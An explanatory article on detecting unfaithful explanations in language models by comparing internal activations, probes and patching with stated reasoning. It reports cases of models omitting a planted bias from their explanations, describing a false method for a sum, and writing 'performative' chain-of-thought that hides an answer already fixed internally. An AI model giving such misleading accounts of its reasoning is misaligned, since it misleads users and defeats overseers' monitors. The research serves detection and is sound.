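# Detecting unfaithful explanations by comparing a language model's internal computation with its stated reasoning

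## What is compared, and why reading the text is not enough

The reasons a language model gives for an answer can differ from the process that produced the answer. Researchers look for such differences by measuring the model's internal computation as it answers and comparing the measurements with its written explanation. Two-digit addition illustrates the idea.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One combines something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and works like a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer. When the researchers then asked Claude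 how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced this longer conversation too and found the same two paths behind the 95, so a change of method between the two prompts does not explain the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its computation.

A reader would find no error in the reply. Its arithmetic is right, it reaches 95, and a teacher would explain the sum the same way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums through whatever internal mechanisms training produced. They trace a simplified replacement for the model, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But for this sum they offer a specific alternative to the written account, which a reader could not have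 found by rereading the reply.

### What there is to measure

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes one token at a time. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector starts as a code for the token, and a stack of layers then revises it. In a typical layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and a part called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes what is now at the position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it:

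$$h' = h + \text{attention}(h,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and position. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these activations or change them while the model is running.

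Activations come without labels, so somebody has to work out what they stand for. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from them. Suppose the property is whether the model will answer (A). The researcher records the vector $h$ at the end of a thousand questions, notes which ones the model went on to answer with (A), and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

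$$p(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out high for those and low for the rest. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations carried information about the coming answer before the model wrote it. Whether the model used that information is a separate matter. To find out, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by activation patching: copying an activation from one run into another and seeing whether the output changes.

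### Explanations before and after the answer

A rationale is any text in which a model gives reasons for its answer. Claude's account of the sum is a post-hoc explanation, a rationale that the model writes after answering, so it cannot affect the answer of 95.

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and reads it back as it goes on, so the text is part of the computation. The model $M$ receives a question $x$, samples a chain of thought $c$ from $M(\cdot \mid x)$, and then samples its answer from $M(\cdot \mid x, c)$. It can use a result from one sentence in the next. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to describe the real process than an explanation written after the answer, but the answer may still depend little on the text. The model also computes every token with a full pass through its layers, which the text does not show. Turpin wrote in a 2023 post, *Unfaithful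 Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, that the process that produces the explanation is still a black box.

It is unclear whether a post-hoc explanation could be accurate other than by luck. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model has no access to the process behind its own output, so real introspection is unlikely. This seems too strong as a claim about the architecture, because attention lets later positions read from what the layers computed at earlier ones, including the positions where the answer took shape. Whether models use this information when they explain themselves is an empirical question.

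Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithful rationales from plausible ones, and most of the later work relies on this distinction. A rationale is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces people. Claude's explanation that it carried the one is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show why that combination matters with the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

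They also argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, since people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system decides. The same objection applies to an LLM judge, a second language model that a researcher prompts to assess a rationale from its text alone.

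Jacovi and Goldberg called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than with a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so all of them will eventually fail a strict test.

### Tests that use behaviour alone

In most early attempts to measure faithfulness, researchers changed the input text and observed the answer, without examining the model's internal computation.

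Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer changed. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to their main model, a 175-billion-parameter dialogue assistant. In one test, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer stays the same however early the cut comes, the text looks like post-hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer the model had already reached. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The sets ranked in almost the same order when the researchers inserted a mistake into the text and let the model continue from there.

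Two further edits tested for hidden work. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, which counts against the idea that the extra tokens merely buy the model time to compute in silence. Paraphrasing the reasoning cost almost nothing, which counts against a private code in the wording. Model size mattered too: on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did. (These are models of 2023, and the results are history rather than a guide to current systems.)

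For a single explanation, such a test can mislead in both directions. If the answer stays the same after every cut, the model may still have gone through the same steps in its layers before writing them down, in which case the text is redundant but true. If the answer changes, the text matters, but possibly for some reason other than the argument it spells out. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be both post-hoc and faithful, or neither. They name as a key limitation that they had no separate view of the model's internal process.

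Another approach is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with a built-in bias. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the bias pointed to a wrong option, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. For example, when asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence, Claude normally said yes, explaining that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the answer to every worked example was (A), it wrote that the phrase is not common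 in soccer and chose (A), "implausible".

This test gives strong evidence about the planted cue but none about the rest of the explanation. It can't be applied to ordinary questions, where nobody knows the cause of the answer in advance. It also requires a model that is swayed by the cue, and newer models are swayed less and less often.

That last problem is one reason why Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried something else. Their premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They showed a model a case, for example a patient's profile, and collected its answer and its explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that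 the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the predictor's gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. If explanations raise its accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Over 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, Mayne and colleagues found NSGs of 11.0 to 36.5%, which correspond to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations also produced a higher NSG than those other models wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. This is modest evidence against the view that models have no access to their own processes.

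These averages can hide bad explanations. In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong guess. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

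An explanation can describe a model's input-output behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the process. For example, someone who accepted Claude's explanation that it carries the one would correctly predict its answers to 37+59 and to any other sum it gets right.

Different tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in questions for three small open models and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In at least 80% of these cases the chain of thought did not mention the hint, so the usual rule flags it as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the flagged texts. For one model and one type of hint, replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in 60% of the flagged cases, which shows that the model was relying on the text in those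 cases. Another test trained the model to unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether its answer without a chain of thought changed. For the same model, at least half of the flagged texts that this test could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Another of the three models scored higher than this one on the dots test but lower on the unlearning test.

Some of the disagreement may come from the edits. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's answer, that the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and that a model may still name a text's sentiment after every emotional word has been removed. An answer may therefore change because the edited text is odd, and an unchanged answer may mean only that the model fell back on what it learned in training.

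### Ways for the text and the process to differ

"Unfaithful" covers three different mismatches, and the evidence that would establish one does not establish the others.

A model's stated reasoning can omit a cause of its answer. The standard example is Turpin's biased prompts, where the bias influenced the model's answers but its explanations didn't mention it. Every explanation omits nearly everything, so calling one unfaithful because of an omission requires a standard for which causes matter enough to mention, as Zaman and Srivastava stress. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint, so the text can be incomplete and still influence the answer.

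A model's written explanation can state a false cause for its answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but the researchers found a different process at work inside the model. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had run a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. This is weaker evidence than they have for the sum, because their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes and could have missed the calculation.

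The text can also come after the decision. This is true of post-hoc explanations by definition, so it is only of interest for a chain of thought, where it means that the reasoning merely looks like the route to the answer. Every sentence in late reasoning may be true, since the fault is in the timing, but late reasoning often has other faults too. Anthropic describes Claude working backwards from a hint about the answer to a hard problem, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The text then comes late, leaves out the hint, and presents the steps as a derivation when they were not one.

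### Five choices behind every score

Methods that look inside the model try to supply what the behavioural tests lack, a second account of the same answer. Most of them end in a discrepancy score, a number for how far an internal signal and the written rationale disagree. Schematically,

$$D = d\big(f(s),\ g(t)\big)$$

where $s$ is the internal signal, $t$ is what the researcher takes from the text, $f$ and $g$ translate the two into a common form, and $d$ measures the distance. That makes four choices, and the fifth is the set of labelled cases on which somebody trains or tests the score. Here is how they might go in two simple measures, both invented for illustration:

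| Choice | Checking the explanation of 36+59 | Checking for late reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signal | Traced components that affect the 95 | A probe's reading of the coming answer, after each sentence |
| Taken from the text | Each step the explanation claims | The answer that the sentences so far support |
| Common space | A list of intermediate results | Probabilities over the answer options |
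| Distance or decision rule | Share of claimed steps with no internal counterpart | Average gap between the two probabilities |
| Labels | Sums for which researchers have confirmed the method by intervention | Questions on which the model demonstrably fixed its answer early |

Each choice can spoil the result even if the others are sound. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. The common space is perhaps the least obvious danger. A vector of several thousand numbers and an English sentence have no natural unit in common, so someone has to build a translation between them, and an error in it looks exactly like unfaithfulness. In the left-hand column, the result depends heavily on whether "carried the 1" counts as the same intermediate result as "ends in 5". Under a strict rule, the explanation counts as false, but under a lenient one it gets credit for getting the last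 digit from 6+9, which is what the model did.

The labels require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what produced the answer. Researchers lack this for ordinary questions, so they rely either on human judgement, which has the weakness Jacovi and Goldberg described, or on cases where they set up the cause of the answer themselves.

When rationales are labeled as faithful or unfaithful, a score is usually evaluated by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the score ranks a random unfaithful case above a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two unfaithful rationales score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one unfaithful and one faithful rationale, and the unfaithful one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

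Even when a score has a good AUROC, most of its alarms can be false if unfaithful rationales are rare. For example, suppose a threshold catches 80% of unfaithful rationales and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. If 50 of 1,000 rationales are unfaithful, it flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 faithful ones, so about seven in ten alarms are false.

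## Comparing what influenced the answer with what influenced the explanation

If an explanation describes how a model reached its answer, the same parts of the question should presumably influence both the answer and the explanation. Suppose a model says that a film review is negative because it contains the word "boring". Hiding that word should change the answer and make the model less likely to give that explanation. If the answer depends on "boring" but the explanation depends mostly on the film's title, the explanation probably doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

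Two measures for post-hoc explanations turn this expectation into a score. CC-SHAP compares how much each token of the question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. Causal Faithfulness (CaF) makes the same comparison for each token at each layer. Both measures compare lists of influences on text the model wrote, so they don't require translating between English sentences and activations. However, they also don't take the meaning of the explanation into account.

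### Contributions of each token

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, built CC-SHAP on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the $N$ tokens of the question, and the payout is the probability the model gives to its answer. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on that probability when it joins a subset $S$ of the other tokens:

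$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{val(S \cup \{j\}) - val(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $val(S)$ is the probability when the model sees only the tokens in $S$ and the rest are masked. The binomial coefficient makes every subset size count equally. (The formula in the paper lacks the factor $1/N$, but this makes no difference, since the next step divides it out.)

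Suppose a review consists of two tokens, "deeply boring", and the probability of "negative" is 0.2 with both masked, 0.3 with only "deeply" visible, 0.6 with only "boring" visible and 0.9 with both visible. "Deeply" adds 0.1 on its own and 0.3 when "boring" is already visible, so its value is the average, 0.2. "Boring" adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when "deeply" is already visible, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.7.

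A question of $N$ tokens has $2^N$ subsets, too many to run, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of about $2N$ subsets. They then divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives every token a share between −1 and 1. For the explanation, they do this separately for each token the model writes and average the shares. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the list of shares for the answer and the list for the explanation. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and −1 if they are exact opposites.

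The evaluation covered 11 open models, from GPT-2 to Falcon-40b, with 100 questions from each of five tasks. Average scores for post-hoc explanations ranged from −0.27 to 0.25. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions, and scores showed no clear trend with model size.

GPT-2 is the best argument for comparing contributions. It is a weak model whose output largely stays the same when its input is edited, so several tests that edit the input rated either all of its explanations faithful or none of them. CC-SHAP gave GPT-2's post-hoc explanations average scores close to zero, which at least reflect something about how the model used the question.

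Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's outputs. They call similar contributions a necessary condition for faithfulness, and don't claim to have measured faithfulness itself.

### Patching activations from one run into another

Shapley values give the importance of a word but not the place in the model where it matters. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, added the layers by using activation patching, which takes three runs. Suppose the model has to say whether two sentences contradict each other:

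- **Clean run.** The model reads "A man is asleep" and "A man is awake", and gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9.
- **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes "asleep" to "awake", and the probability of "contradiction" falls to 0.1.
- **Patched run.** The model reads the corrupted text again, but at one token position $i$ and one layer $l$ the researcher overwrites its activation with the one from the clean run. The remaining layers carry on from there. Say the probability of "contradiction" recovers to 0.5.

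The total effect of the change is the clean probability minus the corrupted one, here 0.8. The indirect effect of the activation is what patching it restores:

$$IE_{i,l} = p_{\text{patched}(i,l)} - p_{\text{corrupted}}$$

In the example it is 0.4, half of the total effect. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports a similar ratio and calls it "faithfulness", but there the word refers to how much of the clean behaviour a component restores, not to explanations.

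Yeo and colleagues patch every layer at every position from the replaced word onwards. Earlier positions can't read later ones, so their activations are identical in both runs and patching them would do nothing. The indirect effects on the answer fill a matrix $C_a$, with one entry for each position and layer. A second matrix, $C_e$, holds the effects on the explanation, averaged over all of its tokens. The score is

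$$\text{CaF} = 1 - \text{cosine distance}(C_e, C_a) = \frac{\sum_{i,l} C_a^{i,l}\, C_e^{i,l}}{\lVert C_a\rVert\,\lVert C_e\rVert}$$

Here is an invented case with two words and two layers:

| Effect on | Word 1, layer 1 | Word 1, layer 2 | Word 2, layer 1 | Word 2, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Explanation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.16. The lengths of the two lists are √0.42 ≈ 0.648 and √0.36 = 0.6, so CaF is 0.16 / (0.648 × 0.6), or about 0.41.

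Yeo and colleagues also compute the score after summing the effects over layers or over words. In this example, summing over layers gives (0.7, 0.3) for the answer and (0.6, 0.4) for the explanation, and the similarity rises to 0.98. Summing over words gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), for a similarity of 0.47. So the answer and the explanation depend on the same words, but at different layers.

The cosine ignores the size of the effects, so if every effect on the explanation were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0.41, even though the explanation would hardly depend on the replaced word. Also, when all effects are positive, as they are here, the score can't be negative, and even unrelated lists of effects will usually score well above zero. So a CaF of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for an explanation of a different question.

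### Results on six models

Yeo and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used 100 samples from each of three datasets and averaged the results over three random seeds. CoS-E has commonsense questions with five options. In e-SNLI, the model has to say how two sentences relate, and the researchers kept only cases of entailment and contradiction. From ComVE, they took statements that violate common sense, which the model had to recognise as illogical.

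All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Model | CoS-E: CC-SHAP | CoS-E: CaF | e-SNLI: CC-SHAP | e-SNLI: CaF | ComVE: CC-SHAP | ComVE: CaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 62 | 13 | 65 | 8 | 82 | −6 |
| 2B chat | 74 | 25 | 64 | 11 | 98 | 44 |
| 9B | 35 | 18 | 37 | 26 | 47 | 24 |
| 9B chat | 89 | 39 | 91 | 41 | 91 | 40 |
| 27B | 40 | 34 | 62 | 34 | 82 | 39 |
| 27B chat | 15 | 37 | 54 | 39 | 76 | 51 |

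The chat version has the higher CaF in all nine pairs, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that the training that turns a base model into a chat model makes its explanations more faithful. That may be right, but a difference in prompts could also have contributed, because the base models saw three worked examples and the chat models saw none. The paper also reports that CaF rises with model size, which holds for the base models. Among the chat models, CaF rises from 2B to 9B on CoS-E and e-SNLI but falls by two points on both from 9B to 27B.

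The two measures disagree badly. On CoS-E, the 9B and 27B chat models have almost the same CaF scores, 39 and 37, but their CC-SHAP scores are 89 and 15. Only CC-SHAP would give someone a strong reason to choose one model over the other for the reliability of its explanations. At 27B, the chat version has a higher CaF but a lower CC-SHAP than the base version on every dataset. Across all 18 pairs of scores in the table, the correlation is only about 0.18.

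CC-SHAP scores also differ widely between papers. On ComVE, Parcalabescu and Frank's averages for post-hoc explanations never exceeded 0.12, while those of Yeo and colleagues ranged from 0.47 to 0.98. The two teams used different models, which may explain part of the gap. But a gap this large makes it unsafe to compare scores between papers, and it suggests that prompts or implementation details affect the scores considerably. Deciding which measure is more accurate requires controlled tests such as those in Zaman and Srivastava's *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025).

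### Unnatural inputs

Yeo and colleagues think CC-SHAP works poorly because computing Shapley values requires running the model on questions with arbitrary words masked out. Most of these fragments are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output may then change because the text is broken rather than because the missing word was important. Masking is a crude way of editing the input, although Parcalabescu and Frank list it as an advantage of CC-SHAP that it needs no specially edited inputs.

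To test this, Yeo and colleagues used pairs of ComVE statements, one logical and one illogical, that differ in only a few words. They kept the pairs where the 2B chat model judged both statements correctly. Because changing those few words changed the answer, a sensible method should rate them as more important than the rest of the sentence. SHAP did so for both statements in about half of the pairs, and activation patching did so in nearly 95%.

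A sceptic might give this result little weight on its own, because the test favours patching almost by construction. Patching measures recovery from a corruption, and the corruption is in exactly those words. Restoring the activations there directly undoes the damage, so high scores are almost guaranteed. SHAP instead measures how much each word matters compared with its absence. In "the man ate a stone", both "ate" and "stone" are needed to make the sentence illogical, even though only "stone" differs from the logical version.

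A similar dispute exists over how to corrupt the input in activation patching. Meng and colleagues, in earlier work on where models store facts, added random noise to the vectors of the key words. Yeo and colleagues compared this method to replacing the words with others of the same token length. After a replacement, the model's probabilities switched from "illogical" to "logical", as they should. After noise, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities, so a patch that helps may be helping the model recover from the noise rather than supplying information about the statement.

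This seems a good reason to prefer replacement, though the procedure still isn't entirely natural. Both texts are now ordinary sentences, but the patched run combines an activation from one with the context of the other, a mixture the model might never produce by itself.

Replacement also limits what CaF can detect. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* notes, the choice of corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. For CoS-E and e-SNLI, Yeo and colleagues replaced words that human annotators had marked as important, so CaF compares how the answer and the explanation respond to a change in those words. If the model chose its answer because the correct option in every worked example was (A), as in Turpin's biased prompts, patching can't reveal the examples' influence. They are the same in the clean and corrupted runs and come before the replaced words. CC-SHAP could in principle detect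 their influence if the researcher masks the examples along with the question.

### The choice of distance

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 questions per task. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced SHAP with two attribution methods that need less compute, and scored 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers by two Llama models. The first method, LIME, masks random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results. The second, layer integrated gradients (LIG), uses the slope of the output with respect to the input.

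For each answer they sampled five explanations, and the cosine turned out to be nearly useless for telling them apart. With LIME, for the larger model on one commonsense dataset, the worst of the five scored 0.077 on average and the best 0.087. Admoni and colleagues therefore also tried Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of importance:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

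where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks and $m$ is the number of tokens. The same explanations now ranged from 0.05 to 0.32. Applied to the four effects in the worked example above, this formula gives −0.7, where the cosine gave 0.41. The choice of distance can thus turn moderate agreement into strong disagreement.

Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP is more stable than other tests across repeated runs, because the input contributions stay almost equal even when the model writes a different explanation. They count this stability as robustness, but a measure of faithfulness ought to be able to give different scores to explanations that state different reasons.

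Even with a better distance measure, the result still depends on the attribution method. For the same model and dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with LIG. Admoni and colleagues also trained the models to prefer the explanations that scored best. This raised the scores, and the improvement carried over to other datasets but not to the other attribution method. They take this to mean that the methods capture different notions of relevance. A less charitable reading is that the models learned to score well on a particular measure, since explanations that had become more faithful in general should have improved under both methods.

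### Whether similar influences make an explanation true

Even if a researcher knew exactly what had influenced the answer and the explanation, a high score would not show that the explanation is true.

An explanation can be influenced by the same parts of the input as the answer and still be false. When Claude added 36 and 59, its answer depended on the digits of the two numbers. Its explanation, that it added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, presumably depended on them too, so the influences would match well even though the explanation was false. Negation causes the same problem, because "I chose this because of the colour" and "the colour played no part" both depend on the word for the colour.

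A difference between what influenced the answer and what influenced the explanation also doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful, so Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that similar influences are necessary for faithfulness looks too strong. An explanation has to do things the answer doesn't, such as forming sentences, defining terms and naming the options the model rejected. It can draw on different words of the question to do these things and still be accurate.

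The layers make this worse for CaF, because there is no reason to expect a model to report a computation at the same layers where it carried it out. If a model could introspect by reading what its layers computed at the position where it answered, the question would influence the explanation through that position, and the two matrices could look quite different. A model that solved the problem again while explaining, and described the textbook method, might match better, so CaF could rank the less faithful model higher.

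Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a test of outputs can catch a model contradicting itself but can't show that an explanation is faithful, because the edit that would expose an inconsistency may not have been tried yet. They compare such tests to a police interrogation, which can take hours to find a contradiction in a suspect's story, and a test of internals to a lie detector, which uses signals the suspect can't easily suppress. They consider CC-SHAP a step toward a test of internals. Yeo and colleagues argue that CaF comes closer than CC-SHAP to the definition of faithfulness, because that definition concerns the process behind an answer. They say that the importance of each word doesn't show how the model processes it, and that the layers carry some of that information. They concede that full proof of faithfulness would require reverse-engineering billions of parameters.

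Both papers are right that the definition concerns a model's internals, which a test confined to outputs can't reach. But measuring internals doesn't bring a test closer to the definition if it measures where the influences fall rather than whether the stated reasons are correct. Parcalabescu and Frank come close to saying this when they observe that a model could use the same parameters to give contradictory answers. A low score is probably more useful than a high one, because it means the explanation drew on different material from the answer. That difference is worth investigating even if it sometimes turns out to be harmless.

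### Testing concepts and finer features

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, object that comparisons of attributions overlook what the activations mean. So they use a second language model to extract the concepts an explanation cites, then check each concept against the activations of the model that gave the explanation. The score is the share of cited concepts that pass. For example, suppose a model answers that the director of the film *Persona* came from Sweden, and explains that the director was Ingmar Bergman. The explanation counts as faithful if "Ingmar Bergman" can be decoded from the model's activations while it processes the question.

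On questions that Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, 68.8% of its explanations passed, compared with 48.4% for the 2B model. This test depends on what the explanation says, so a false reason can fail even if it draws on the right words. But finding Bergman in the activations doesn't prove that the model used him to reach "Sweden". For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues therefore manipulate the activations linked to a concept and check whether the answer changes.

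Researchers can also patch only part of an activation vector. The whole vector mixes many pieces of information, and patching it moves all of them at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), patched such features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school maths problems. They prompted each model with three worked step-by-step solutions followed by the problem, or with the problem alone. Then they copied selected features from the first kind of run into the second and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The change was mostly positive in the 2.8B model, but unreliable and often negative in the 70M model. They conclude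 that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Chen and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt and never compare the features with the reasoning a model writes, so their result concerns the effect of a prompt and can't establish whether any particular explanation is true. In the larger model, the randomly chosen features they used as a control often helped more than those that differed most between the two runs, with a gain of 4.3 against 1.2 in one comparison. They infer that the useful information is spread over many features, but the result could also mean that the features don't isolate what matters. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. If they encoded each run with its own autoencoder, the same feature number may represent different things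 in the two runs.

A feature-level version of CaF would need to measure effects on both the explanation and the answer, using one shared set of features. Researchers could then see whether the two depend on the same features at a given position, which whole-vector patching can't show. Chen and colleagues patched only one position in one early layer, and they leave tracing effects through the successive steps of the reasoning to future work.

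## Comparing the answer a model already holds with what its reasoning says

A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so researchers can compare timing as well as influences. They can check how early the final answer can be predicted from the model's activations, and how early a reader could predict it from the text. If the answer can be predicted much earlier from the activations, the model may have already settled on it while still writing as if it were deliberating.

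### Three readings at each point of the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, made this comparison for two large open models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a broad exam benchmark, and most of its questions test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer from what it had produced so far, using three methods: a probe, forced answers and a monitor.

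The probe uses activations. An ordinary linear probe reads the activation at a single token, and on MMLU it predicted R1's final answer only 32% of the time, little better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which reads the activations of all the tokens so far in one layer and learns how much weight to give each. In its simplest form,

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{q\cdot h_j}}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{i\le t} a_i h_i + b\Big)$$

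where $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $t$ is the number of tokens so far, and training sets $q$, $W$ and $b$. The result $p$ is a probability for each of the four options. Averaged over all positions, this probe predicted R1's final answer 88% of the time. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model doesn't carry its answer in every activation, so a probe has to find the tokens where it appears.

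Forced answering needs no training. The researchers cut off the reasoning, add an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening of an answer, and record the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. This closely resembles Lanham and colleagues' test, which also cuts a chain of thought short.

The monitor is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sees only the question and the reasoning so far and has to infer which option the first model will choose. It is instructed not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" as long as the text doesn't favour an option.

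### The gap between the probe and the monitor

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe assigned option B a probability of more than 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model is already strongly committed to an answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

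On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers started much lower, and all three methods improved gradually together.

To put a number on this, the researchers divided the reasoning into stretches of 5%. In each stretch they compared how fast the probe's accuracy was rising with how fast the monitor's was, and they averaged the differences:

$$\text{performativity rate} = \text{mean over stretches of } \lvert \Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}} \rvert$$

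They calculated the same rate with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 80% to 95% over the whole reasoning, and the monitor's rises in a straight line from 10% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.85, so the rate is 0.70. If the monitor instead stayed 30 points behind the probe at every step, the rate would be 0, even though the text would always reveal less than the activations. The rate measures how much the monitor catches up, so readers also need the accuracy curves to see how far behind it is.

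Boppana and colleagues conclude that easier questions produce more performative reasoning, since the model can recall the answer at once and doesn't need the text. The difference between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA questions is large for R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA is still about half its rate on MMLU. They also ran the MMLU questions on smaller versions of R1 and found that the larger the model, the better the probe could predict the answer at the start. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The amount of performative reasoning therefore probably depends on how hard a question is for the particular model.

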